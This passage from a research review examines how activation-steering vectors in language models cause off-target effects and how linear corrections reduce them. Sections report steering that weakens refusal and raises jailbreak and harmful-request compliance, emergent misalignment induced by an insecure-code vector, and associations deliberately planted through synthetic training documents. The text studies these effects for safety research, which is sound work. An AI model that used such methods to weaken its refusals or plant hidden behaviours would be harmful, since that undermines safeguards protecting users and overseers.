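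The evidence for the map is weaker than the evidence for separate readouts. Adding the map to the probe raised the correlation by only 0.05 to 0.10. In an earlier version with a fixed penalty, the map did worse than the probe alone in both comparisons on Gemma-3-12B. Ong and colleagues introduced the tuned penalty after seeing that result. When they scored all 67 behaviours, including those the probes detected poorly, the map again did slightly worse than the probe alone on Gemma-3-12B. The map helped most consistently on Qwen2.5-7B.

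A second test measured only how often the propagation map predicted the direction of a change correctly. Among the tenth of effects it forecast to be largest, the predicted sign was correct in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosines were correct in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases in their own top tenth. Ong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in a matched comparison, so this test is not evidence that the map predicts signs better than cosines do.

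Both methods may be picking up the terse-to-elaborate axis. A predictor that places a steering vector on the correct side of that axis will get many of the large effects right, even with little information about individual pairs. On Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the forecasts still predicted the measured effects after the researchers subtracted each measured behaviour's average response, so they capture more than those averages. But subtracting the averages does not remove the axis, so it is unclear how much the forecasts capture beyond it.

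The forecasts are less useful for finding the largest effects. Ong and colleagues selected five behaviours for each new steering vector and checked how many were among the largest tenth of measured effects. When they used the forecasts to select behaviours, 25–34% were in that group. When they chose the behaviours that had responded most to other vectors, 42–54% were, although that method requires an existing cross-effect matrix.

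### Why the true shift is hard to read

Most of the error behind the low correlations must come after the map W, in the probes or in what the probes leave out. To check whether the map was at fault, Ong and colleagues steered the model, recorded the actual change in the later activation and applied the same probes to it. This removes every error due to W, yet the correlations were still only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, which is higher than with the map on Gemma-3-12B and slightly lower on the other two models.

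If cautious replies in ordinary text are often about medicine, a caution probe may respond partly to the medical topic. Steering for caution on a coding question would not change the topic, so the probe would miss part of the effect. Another limitation is that the probes sit only four or five layers after the steered layer, with 10 to 22 layers still to come. To forecast the reply, a readout has to capture what those layers will do with the change, and fitting it to unsteered scores doesn't ensure this.

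Steering may also produce activations unlike any in the text used to fit the probes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with natural changes in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used two tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They gave each model ten worked examples, either intact or with the answers shuffled, and used steering to restore the correct behaviour on the shuffled version. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference between the activations for the intact and shuffled prompts. When the researchers shortened the vectors to that median length, steering had almost no effect.

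A probe fitted to natural differences may well give misleading scores for a change 77 times as large. But Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering was especially strong in them, and they compared prompts that differed only in the order of the example answers. The ratios may be much smaller for Ong and colleagues' vectors, which in the Gemma models were at most a tenth as long as an average activation, although this doesn't show how they compare with natural differences between replies.

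The strongest evidence about where the error lies comes from refitting the readouts. Ong and colleagues fitted a new linear readout for each measured behaviour, using the true activation shifts and measured effects for all steered behaviours except one. Applied to the true shift of the behaviour left out, these readouts reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the steered behaviours, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.23. The later activation therefore contains much more information about side effects than the original probes recover, and one fixed linear readout per behaviour can extract a good deal of it.

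This supports a linear account in which steering vectors and readouts are separate objects. But fitting the readouts requires steering dozens of behaviours and rating the replies, so they can't predict effects in a model that nobody has steered yet. Part of their success may also come from patterns that many steering vectors share, since copying the measured effects of the most similar known vector, without any readout, gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.52.

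### One vector, opposite effects

So far, we have used one average J for each model. If J varies enough between prompts, the same vector can raise a readout on some prompts and lower it on others, and the average J would not show this difference.

Shih and colleagues demonstrated this dependence in an artificial task. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One part of the state was a bit whose value depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one token without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state was the one implied by the edited bit and the upcoming move in 80% and 91% of test cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they swapped the upcoming move, the next state changed accordingly.

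Here the later layers combined the edit with other information in the prompt, so the edit's effect on the next state depended on the next move. The route through the model also varied between the two versions of the task. In one, removing a single attention connection at layer 22 eliminated 94% of the effect, while in the other no single component accounted for more than 24%. However, the model had been trained on this kind of updating, and ordinary steering vectors for style or safety may involve less of it.

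*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* reports a reversal with a standard difference-of-means vector. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and the model prefers the answer whose basin has the highest total probability. The hypothesis holds that directions labelled as correctness or safety follow this preference. If so, adding one should strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers, right or wrong.

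The steering experiment used Gemma-3-4B-PT, a base model without chat training, on two multiple-choice tests, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. To build the vector, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of correct answers and subtracted the average for wrong ones, using 100 questions from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench. They then added the vector on new questions at ten strengths up to 0.10 and measured the change in each answer's average log-probability per token. The answer the model had already preferred gained more, whether it was correct or wrong, even though the vector and the definition of "correct" stayed the same.

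A steering vector can add a preference for correct answers or amplify the preferences a model already has. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.0 in log-probability on one question and trails by 1.0 on another. A vector that adds 0.2 in favour of correct answers changes the gaps to 1.2 and −0.8, improving both. A vector that enlarges every gap by 20% changes them to 1.2 and −1.2, which makes the second worse. Both vectors have the same effect on the first question, so testing only questions the model already gets right would not reveal the difference.

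The choice of training questions may explain much of the reversal. The researchers built the steering vectors only from questions on which the model already preferred the correct answer. In those examples, the correct answer is always the preferred one, so the difference of means cannot separate correctness from preference, just as it cannot separate politeness from length when the polite texts are also longer. Vectors built from questions on which the model preferred the wrong answer pointed in roughly the opposite direction when plotted in two dimensions. If preference cancels out in an equal mix of both kinds of question, a vector built from that mix might favour correct answers more consistently. Testing one would show whether the reversal comes from the model or from the examples.

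The evidence about probes is broader, covering four models and three multiple-choice datasets. The researchers trained one correctness probe on questions where the model preferred the correct answer and another on questions where it preferred the wrong one. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first probe chose correct answers more often than a baseline that ranked answers by average log-probability, and the second chose them less often than the baseline. The difference was smaller for written-out solutions to maths problems in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the first probe chose the correct answer 79% of the time and the second 71%. These results make it more plausible that the directions follow the model's preferences, but a direction's behaviour as a probe is weak evidence about its effect in steering.

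The evidence for the reversal comes from one small base model and two multiple-choice tests. The reversal may well extend to other questions with a fixed set of competing answers. It is less clear whether it extends to traits such as politeness or initiative, because these have no correct answer for the model to have preferred or rejected beforehand.

If similar reversals occur for off-target effects, the entries of a cross-effect matrix will depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose that steering for confidence strengthens existing preferences, and that we also measure its effect on accuracy. If accuracy rises by 0.2 on 80 prompts and falls by 0.2 on 20, the average effect is +0.12. With 50 prompts of each kind, the average is zero, and a significance test might not detect an effect even though accuracy changed on every prompt. Frequent reversals seem less likely for Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours,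 because it was mainly each pair's average effect that repeated in their data.

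## Can training link two behaviours whose vectors do not overlap?

Training can link two such behaviours, at least when researchers create the link deliberately. Feng and colleagues suggested that trait vectors overlap because the traits go together in human text, but they did not change their model's training data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues did in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), where they taught a model that an invented character has two unrelated habits. When they steered the model toward one habit, the other appeared as well, even after they had made the steering vector orthogonal to the second habit's vector.

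### Planting an association

The experiment used three characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing in order to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, the researchers took four steps:

1. Have another language model write 1,000 documents about the character, in styles from encyclopedia entries to news articles, and mix them with an equal amount of ordinary web text.
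2. Train Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, to predict the next token in these documents.
3. Fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) with 1,000 questions and answers that show only one habit, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal.
4. Ask about the other habit, for example the model's favourite tree, and have a judge count the answers that show it.

The second habit appeared in 49–93% of answers after both kinds of training, but in 0% when the model was trained only on the documents or only to prefer owls. The effect also appeared in a second model, gpt-oss-20B, for all three characters, at rates as low as 23%.

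The link was specific to the habits in the documents. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a similar habit that the documents did not describe, such as loving cats or being interested in chemistry, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. The link did not always work in both directions. Training on acacias brought out the owl habit, but training the model to discourage friendships never brought out the rubber-duck style, possibly because the training answers were in ordinary prose.

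Links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents in which lovers of acacias also love the city of Gumi, and checked that no document connected owls with Gumi. After fine-tuning on owls, the model named Gumi as its favourite city every time. The equivalent rates for the other two characters were 71% and 64%. A search of the training text for traits that occur together would not find this indirect link.

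### Steering toward one habit

To test steering, Hahm and colleagues went back to the model that had been trained only on the documents. They built a difference-of-means vector for each habit from up to 500 replies that showed it and up to 500 that showed a contrasting habit or a refusal. For owls, the contrast could be a preference for eagles. They then added the owl vector to one layer at a time, trying all 32 layers and several strengths, and asked the model about trees.

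The table gives the highest rate of the second habit at any layer and strength.

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model that had not read the documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steered model that had read them | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| The same, after removing the overlap | 70% | 80% | 60% |

For the last row, they subtracted from the owl vector its projection onto the acacia vector, separately at each layer:

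v′ = v_owl − [(v_owl·v_acacia) / |v_acacia|²] v_acacia.

The corrected vector v′ satisfies v′·v_acacia = 0, so the leakage formula predicts no change in the projection onto the acacia vector. The corrected vectors still raised the intended habit to 100% for all three characters.

Each rate comes from only ten answers, so the last two rows differ by one answer per character. Each is also the maximum over many settings, which biases it upward, and the second habit appeared only in limited ranges of layers and strengths. These data show that the effect survived removing the overlap, but not whether it weakened slightly.

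### What the projection test rules out

The test shows that overlap with the extracted acacia vector at the steered layer cannot be the whole cause. The owl vector may still overlap with something relevant that the acacia vector only partly captured.

Suppose that reading the documents gave the model a direction for the character Acaciawl itself, and write activations with coordinates for owls, acacias and Acaciawl, in that order. Let v_owl = (1, 0, 1) and v_acacia = (0, 1, 1). Their inner product is 1 and the squared length of v_acacia is 2, so the projection step subtracts half of v_acacia from v_owl and leaves (1, −0.5, 0.5). The result is orthogonal to v_acacia but keeps half of the character component. If later layers favour acacia answers by one unit per unit of the second coordinate and two per unit of the third, v_owl raises them by 2 and the corrected vector still raises them by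 0.5.

Li and Kasneci (2026) report a similar result for refusal in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They steered models toward traits such as self-awareness and measured how often jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) succeeded. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered it only to 33.6%, but removing a single direction found by optimisation lowered it to 15.7%. The optimisation rewarded refusal and pushed the rate below that of the unsteered model, so it probably did more than undo an overlap. Even so, a projection test can fail because researchers removed the wrong direction.

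Later layers could also restore what the projection removed. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly the model represented another, although the two were orthogonal. Hahm and colleagues steered one layer at a time and did not constrain the rest of the network. This explanation is partly the same as the previous one, because an effect of later layers can also be described as a poor choice of readout. It could be tested by removing the acacia component at every later layer while steering. If the model still gave acacia answers, the extracted vector would have to be missing part of what produces them.

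### Learned by the model or built into the vector?

The first row of the table helps separate effects of what the model learned from effects of how researchers built the vector. For that row, Hahm and colleagues ran the same contrast texts through a model that had not been trained on the documents, and built a new owl vector from its activations. Any difference in length or tone between the owl texts and the others would have affected both vectors. Only the model trained on the documents began to prefer acacias, so the effect depends on what the model learned.

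A weak vector probably does not explain the zeros in the model that had not read the documents. The researchers also told the models to act out the first habit, using instructions placed before the conversation. These instructions never mentioned the second habit, but it appeared in 45–56% of answers from the models that had read the documents and in none from the model that had not.

A learned association can still enter the vector, because activations depend on the model's weights as well as on the text. A model trained on text about Acaciawl may represent the character whenever someone tells it to love owls. The owl vector would then include part of the character's representation, even if the contrast texts were perfectly matched.

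It is uncertain how far the result extends to associations that nobody planted. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents specified that each preference indicates the other, and that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary text rarely states a rule so plainly, let alone in a thousand documents. The model was also small by current standards, and Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism and realistic training data to future work. Their experiment shows that training can create an off-target effect, but not that it created the ones Ong and colleagues measured.

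### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

Emergent misalignment may be a link of this kind that nobody planted deliberately. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, sometimes give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* whether a steering vector can have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added these averaged differences to the original model at layers 22–25 while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its reply.

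The table shows the percentage of coherent, harmful replies on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts).

| | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original model with insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original model with secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

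Steering with the insecure-code vector produced more harmful replies than the corresponding fine-tuning in all six models tested, with rates of 11–58% on the first set and 15–62% on the second. These rates are sensitive to the setting. For example, steering only layers 24–25 of Qwen3.5-27B gave a rate of 0.3% on StrongREJECT.

The secure-code comparison suggests that the insecure examples matter, but it is an imperfect control because Cao and colleagues did not rescale the secure-code vector, so steering with it may simply have been weaker. They also cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusal, so a comparison with a random vector of the same length is important.

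### A shared persona or a contaminated vector?

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn to represent many kinds of character from their training text. Training on insecure code then strengthens the representation of a malicious character, so the model also shows that character's other traits. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) discusses a general version, the persona selection model, in which later training brings out one persona. Hahm and colleagues based their hypothesis on the same idea. This idea does not predict how coherent the persona will be, or whether the persona accounts for all of the model's behaviour.

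A contaminated vector is the simpler explanation for Cao and colleagues' results. Their vector contains every average change that fine-tuning made on those prompts, and the fine-tuned model already complied with many harmful requests. If one of those changes weakened refusal, adding the vector would reproduce the compliance without any persona. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so they cannot distinguish a malicious character from a model that has stopped refusing. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for other traits can also weaken refusal. Steering Qwen 14B toward self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and such increases correlated with the vector's overlap with the refusal direction.

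A persona might explain why training on code changed refusal in the first place, which contamination does not. The best evidence for a persona comes from answers to open-ended questions, which give a model nothing harmful to comply with. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" direction. This direction was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training data, and steering with it made the model misaligned.

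In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this work to four open models. For each model, they selected about 30 directions with labels such as sarcasm or manipulation from those that fine-tuning on harmful advice had changed most. About a fifth caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen directions from the same pool had almost no effect.

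Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective directions, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, although fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on them did. This weakens the case that the stories are the source, but does not refute it. Hahm and colleagues' documents also had no visible effect until further training, prompting or steering brought out one of the habits.

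In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a design that almost excludes accidental differences in the contrast texts. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical replies after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, so the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker, not the words of the reply. For each of four subjects, he reduced these differences to a space of four dimensions out of 5,120. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four spaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

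Adding the shared component to the unmodified model raised the rate of misaligned answers step by step from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of equal length had no effect. However, reckless answers are the intended effect of a vector for recklessness. The experiment shows that one component can affect many subjects, as can Vetter and colleagues' directions. Neither result shows that a vector for an innocuous trait activates the persona.

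Nadaf also tested whether narrow fine-tuning depends on this component. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked that learning itself and not just its generalization to other behaviour. Removing the component from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. These figures come from one model and a single author.

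No one has tested the insecure-code vector with the kind of control that Hahm and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues compared it with a vector trained on secure code, but they steered the same model with both. Whatever led the model to turn the insecure-code vector into harmful replies was therefore already present in the original model. To find out whether the model had learned it from stories about villains, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without those stories, and build the vector in each from the same texts.

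## How much of the effect does a fixed linear correction remove?

A fixed linear correction can make steering vectors exactly orthogonal, but in tests so far it has removed only part of the off-target effects in the text, and in some models almost none. In the best result, a correction more than doubled a measure of selectivity in a small model, but mostly by pushing other concepts below their normal level rather than returning them to it.

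### What each correction guarantees

Several methods correct for overlap, and they guarantee different things. In the earlier example, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), so adding one unit of v_A raises the projection on v_B by 0.6. The table shows the vector each method would use in place of v_A to steer A.

| Method | Vector for A | Length | Projection on v_A | Projection on v_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
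| No correction | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Projection | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Sequential, A first | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sequential, B first | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Symmetric | (0.95, −0.32) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Gram inverse | (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

Projection subtracts from v_A its component along v_B. With three or more vectors, we have to remove v_A's component in the span of the others in a single step. If we subtract the component along v_B and then the component along v_C, the second subtraction brings back some of v_B unless v_B and v_C are orthogonal.

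Sequential orthogonalisation (the Gram–Schmidt procedure) takes the vectors in a fixed order. It keeps the first, removes the first's direction from the second, removes both directions from the third, and so on, rescaling each result to length one. The new vectors are orthogonal to one another, but each is orthogonal only to the original vectors before it in the order. If A comes first, its vector doesn't change, and steering with it still moves the projection on the original v_B by 0.6.

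Symmetric orthogonalisation treats all the vectors alike. It replaces V with VG^(−1/2), whose columns are the orthonormal vectors closest to the originals. This is the same operation as the whitening with VVᵀ described earlier. In the example, A becomes (0.95, −0.32) and B becomes (0.32, 0.95). The new vectors are perpendicular to each other, but the new vector for A still has a projection of 0.32 on the original v_B, about half the initial leak.

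The Gram inverse changes the strengths of the vectors but not the vectors themselves. If a user requests strengths w, the correction applies G⁻¹w instead, so the projections change by GG⁻¹w = w, as requested. For one unit of A, this gives 1.5625·v_A − 0.9375·v_B = (1, −0.75), the dual vector of v_A. With two vectors, the dual vector points in the same direction as the result of projection but is longer. With more, it removes the overlap with all the others at once.

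All of these guarantees concern projections at the steered layer, so the habit that Hahm and colleagues planted could survive a projection that fully met them.

### The cost of nearly parallel vectors

Correcting with the Gram inverse means steering with dual vectors, which get longer as the overlap between the original vectors grows. For two unit vectors, each dual vector has length 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and 1.90 at 0.85. At 0.85, the dual vector for A is 3.60·v_A − 3.06·v_B, two large terms that partly cancel.

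Because the corrected vector is longer, it moves the model's activations almost twice as far for the same projection on A. Shortening it to length one would avoid this, but it would then deliver only 53% of the intended projection.

The subtraction also increases the relative error, because what the two vectors share largely cancels but their independent errors do not. Suppose each vector contains an independent error of length 0.1, at right angles to everything else. The error is then 15% of the corrected vector's length when the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6, and 25% when it is 0.85, compared with 10% before the correction.

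With more than two vectors, one may be close to a combination of several others even if every pair has a low cosine. The usual summary of this overlap is the condition number of the Gram matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It is 1 for orthogonal vectors, 4 for two vectors with a cosine of 0.6, and 12.3 for two with a cosine of 0.85. For the five personality vectors in Bhandari and colleagues' table of cosines, the exact correction would lengthen the vectors moderately, to between 1.2 and 1.5 times their original length.

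### Four values in answers about climate

The fullest test of the Gram inverse is in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026). They wanted a model to emphasise different values for different readers, and chose four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. To build each vector, they ran 1,255 climate questions through the model, once with an instruction to act as someone who cares about the value and once with a neutral instruction, and took the difference in mean activations.

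In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, and the condition number was 24.4. For one unit of social justice, the Gram inverse adds nearly five units of the social justice vector, then subtracts about three units of the future-generations vector and one of the technology vector. The resulting vector is about 2.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine of 0.46 with it.

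A language model judge compared each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same question and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. The target rate is the share of comparisons that the steered reply won on the target value, with ties counting as half. The off-target rate is the average share it won on the other three values. A rate of 50% means no change on balance. The net effect is the target rate minus the off-target rate. The table shows each rate before and after the correction.

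| | Target rate | Off-target rate | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (200 questions) | 55.2% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 42.9% | 5.9 → 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (100 questions) | 50.2% → 52.9% | 48.9% → 48.9% | 1.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (50 questions) | 59.6% → 65.0% | 57.1% → 57.8% | 2.5 → 7.2 |

Pan and colleagues also report that the correction raised the net effect from 1.0 to 3.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In the 3B model, it raised the net effect for vectors built in two other ways, from 3.7 to 7.8 points and from 3.2 to 6.4. The main result was similar with a judge from another model family. On 50 of the questions, the net effect rose from 3.8 to 15.4 points with that judge and from 4.0 to 15.3 with the original. The gain varied more by layer, at 3, 11 and 6 points for layers 10, 14 and 18.

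### Where the gain comes from

The uncorrected vectors had an off-target rate of 49.4%, which means that on average they did not raise the other values. The correction lowered the rate to 42.9%. This drop accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.1 points gained in net effect, and a stronger effect on the target accounts for the other 1.6.

An average near 50% could hide rises and falls that cancel out, so the results for each target value in the 3B model are worth checking. These results are based on single votes instead of majorities, which changes the figures slightly.

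| Target value | Target rate | Off-target rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.9% → 64.8% | 50.7% → 49.7% |
| Technology and economics | 51.9% → 53.1% | 49.9% → 40.1% |
| Social justice | 52.7% → 59.4% | 47.1% → 37.7% |
| Future generations | 55.0% → 50.9% | 49.2% → 46.3% |

The correction brought the off-target rate closer to 50% only for accuracy. The average distance from 50% grew from about 1 percentage point to more than 6. Each rate still averages over three values, so the correction may have fixed some individual rises. But if any change in another concept counts as an off-target effect, the corrected vectors had larger off-target effects overall. That may suit a reader who wants social justice to replace cost calculations, but it is worse for one who wants more about social justice and no other changes.

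The leakage formula predicted that, with a cosine of 0.87, steering for social justice would raise the readout for future generations almost as much as the readout for social justice. The judge's scores showed no such rise on average, so the correction subtracted a leak that was not visible in the text. When Pan and colleagues used the instructions behind the vectors directly on 20 questions, each instruction raised its own value by 2.2 points out of 10 on average and lowered the others by 0.3. The vectors may therefore overlap because every instruction makes the model more opinionated, whatever the opinion, which is how Pan and colleagues describe the shared component. Replies were also limited to 256 tokens, so a paragraph on one value left less room for another.

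Pan and colleagues also steered with the weight vectors of probes for the four values. These vectors were nearly orthogonal (condition number 1.9), but without any correction their net effect in the 3B model was 5.8 points, about the same as the 5.9 points of the heavily overlapping vectors. If overlap were the main reason for the weak selectivity of ordinary steering, the probe vectors should have done much better.

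Steering clearly raised the other values in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the off-target rate was 57.1%. The correction did not reduce this rate, which was 57.8% afterwards. The net effect improved only because the target rate rose. For vectors from a single pair of prompts, the off-target rate fell slightly, from 58.4% to 57.3%.

The correction can weaken a vector's effect on its own target when that vector is nearly linearly dependent on another. The vector for future generations lies close to the one for social justice, and it lost most of this effect after the correction. The correction removes just as much of the social justice vector, but the target rate for social justice went up, so the angles between vectors aren't enough to predict which concept's steering will weaken.

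Human raters saw a different pattern from the language model judge. They compared 240 pairs of replies from the 3B model and chose the steered reply on its target value 15% of the time without the correction and 33% with it. On the other values, they chose it 12% of the time without the correction and 14% with it, so they noticed a stronger target effect but no reduction in off-target effects. Because these percentages count ties and losses together, they can't show whether the raters also saw the other values fall.

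### More values, another subject, and a plain instruction

If the correction works by removing overlap, it should help most where vectors overlap most. Pan and colleagues tested this in both directions, using 50 questions each time. When they split the four climate values into 8, 10 and 12 narrower ones, the condition number, a measure of overlap, rose from 24 to 158, 209 and 330. The correction improved the net effect by 12.5, 10.1 and 11.9 points, compared with 8.1 for four values. The larger gains loosely fit the prediction, although they did not grow steadily with the overlap.

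Pan and colleagues then built four vectors for medical ethics, which were much closer to orthogonal, with a condition number of 5.3. The gain was 11.7 points, more than for the four climate values, though it should have been small. About three quarters of it came from one value, the use of evidence, whose net effect rose from −2.7 to 32.6 points. Most of the rest came from patient autonomy, which gained 13.2 points. They argue that the correction can do more when a vector has little overlap with the others. That may be so, but such a vector also has little leakage to correct, so the gain must come from something else.

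Telling the 3B model to "please emphasize" a value worked about as well as corrected steering. The instruction had a net effect of 16.9 points, compared with 14.0 for steering, and the difference was not statistically significant. Results depended heavily on the wording. On 50 of the questions, three versions of the instruction scored 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2 points, while corrected steering scored 15.3. All three instructions also left the off-target rate below 50%, at 44–49%. Apparently, a writer who stresses one value says less about the others, with or without steering.

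Combining the first instruction with the corrected vectors at half strength gave a net effect of 27.7 points, and the replies were about as fluent as with corrected steering alone. The main argument for using vectors here is that an instruction cannot easily express a ratio, such as 70% of one value and 30% of another. But in a test that requested two or three values at once, the correction's advantage over ordinary steering was 4.5 points and not statistically significant.

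In such mixed requests, the correction helped when the vectors for the requested values had cosines of 0.54 to 0.62, and it hurt at 0.76 and above. For social justice and future generations together (a cosine of 0.87), the correction reduced the net effect of steering from 15.5 points to 3.5. The correction separates similar concepts, which works against a user who wants to increase both. Pan and colleagues suggest (G + βI)⁻¹ as a compromise, where a larger β means a weaker correction. For social justice alone, β = 0.1 would nearly halve the size of the strengths, but the projection on the target would fall from 1 to 0.72, and 0.17 would leak back to future generations. They have not yet shown that this helps in the difficult cases.

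### A correction from measured effects

The Gram inverse ignores everything that happens after the steered layer. Pan and colleagues also tried to use the measured effects of steering, collected in a matrix M whose entries are the changes in each value's score per unit of each vector. Their formula for the strengths was

α = (1/2λ)·G⁻¹Mᵀw,

where w is the request and λ sets the penalty on long steering vectors. In the full version, they replaced G by a matrix that weights each direction by how much it changes the model's output.

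The correction computed from M failed badly. The entries of M averaged about 0.01 on a ten-point scale, and their standard deviation across questions was almost 12 times the mean. The weighted matrix had entries of around 0.0001, so inverting it multiplied the noise by about 10,000 and produced strengths in the millions. Scaled down to a usable size, the strengths were 1.7, 3.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which amounts to raising all four values together. On five test questions, the scaled-down correction never beat the Gram inverse.

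The attempt supports only limited conclusions, partly because its measurements were poor. M describes very small steps, where steering has hardly any effect, and the judge's absolute scores barely reflected the changes. Ong and colleagues instead measured effects over each vector's whole usable range, and they got similar matrices from two halves of the prompts.

Second, the formula was not designed to cancel side effects. It rewards movement in the requested values and penalises long vectors, but not changes in the other values. If side effects followed the overlap exactly, M would equal G, and the formula would return the original request w unchanged. It reduces to the Gram inverse only when M is the identity, when there are no side effects to remove. Cancelling the measured side effects would require the strengths M⁻¹w, the inverse discussed earlier, which Pan and colleagues did not try.

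### Five personality traits

A correction can also change the vectors themselves. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared several forms of orthogonalisation on vectors for the Big Five traits. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait, had the models answer a personality questionnaire in interview style, and asked a language model to rate all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is the difference between its ratings after steering up and after steering down, so it can be at most 4. The table gives averages over the five steered traits.

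| | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect, original vectors | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Target effect, symmetric orthogonalisation | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Largest off-target effect, original vectors | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Largest off-target effect, symmetric orthogonalisation | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Before the correction, steering one trait typically changed some other trait as much as the target trait. Symmetric orthogonalisation lowered the largest off-target effect by about 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral, and didn't weaken the target effect much on average. The exception was neuroticism in Ministral, where the target effect fell from 0.7 to 0.1, but that trait was hardly steerable before the correction. In Bhandari and colleagues' earlier study, the unsteered Ministral model already had the lowest possible neuroticism score, so steering could not lower it.

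We can't infer the other effects from the largest one, and there are no full results for the original vectors to compare against. After symmetric orthogonalisation, the 20 off-target effects in Llama still averaged 2.2 points, about 70% of the average target effect. One of the "soft" methods also produced fully orthogonal vectors, but its results differ from those of the symmetric method by up to 0.3 points. This difference is a rough estimate of the noise, and the average improvements are about the same size.

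Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits remain linked even without linear overlap. However, symmetric orthogonalisation makes the new vectors orthogonal to one another, not to the originals, so the test is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the new vectors kept 83–94% of the original signal in Llama. If these figures are cosines between each new vector and its original, each new vector still has a combined projection of 0.34 to 0.56 on the other four original vectors. Some of the remaining side effects could therefore be ordinary leakage.

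Sequential orthogonalisation does remove each vector's overlap with the original vectors earlier in the sequence, and its results support the same conclusion. In Llama, steering towards conscientiousness and extraversion lowered both traits by about 3 points, probably because the software flipped the vectors' signs, as standard routines for this calculation can do. Removing a component can't itself reverse a vector, because what is left always has a positive or zero inner product with the original. Ignoring signs, the off-target effects averaged 1.6 points in Llama, compared with 2.2 for the symmetric method, while the target effect was about the same. For conscientiousness, three of the four off-target effects fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but extraversion still moved by 2.3. In Ministral, the average was 1.6 points, compared with 1.7.

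This suggests that removing more of the overlap removes more of the side effects in at least one model, but that a large part of them remains regardless. Some of the remainder may come from the ratings, because one judge scored all five traits on the same replies, and a warm, confident reply could get high scores on several traits at once.

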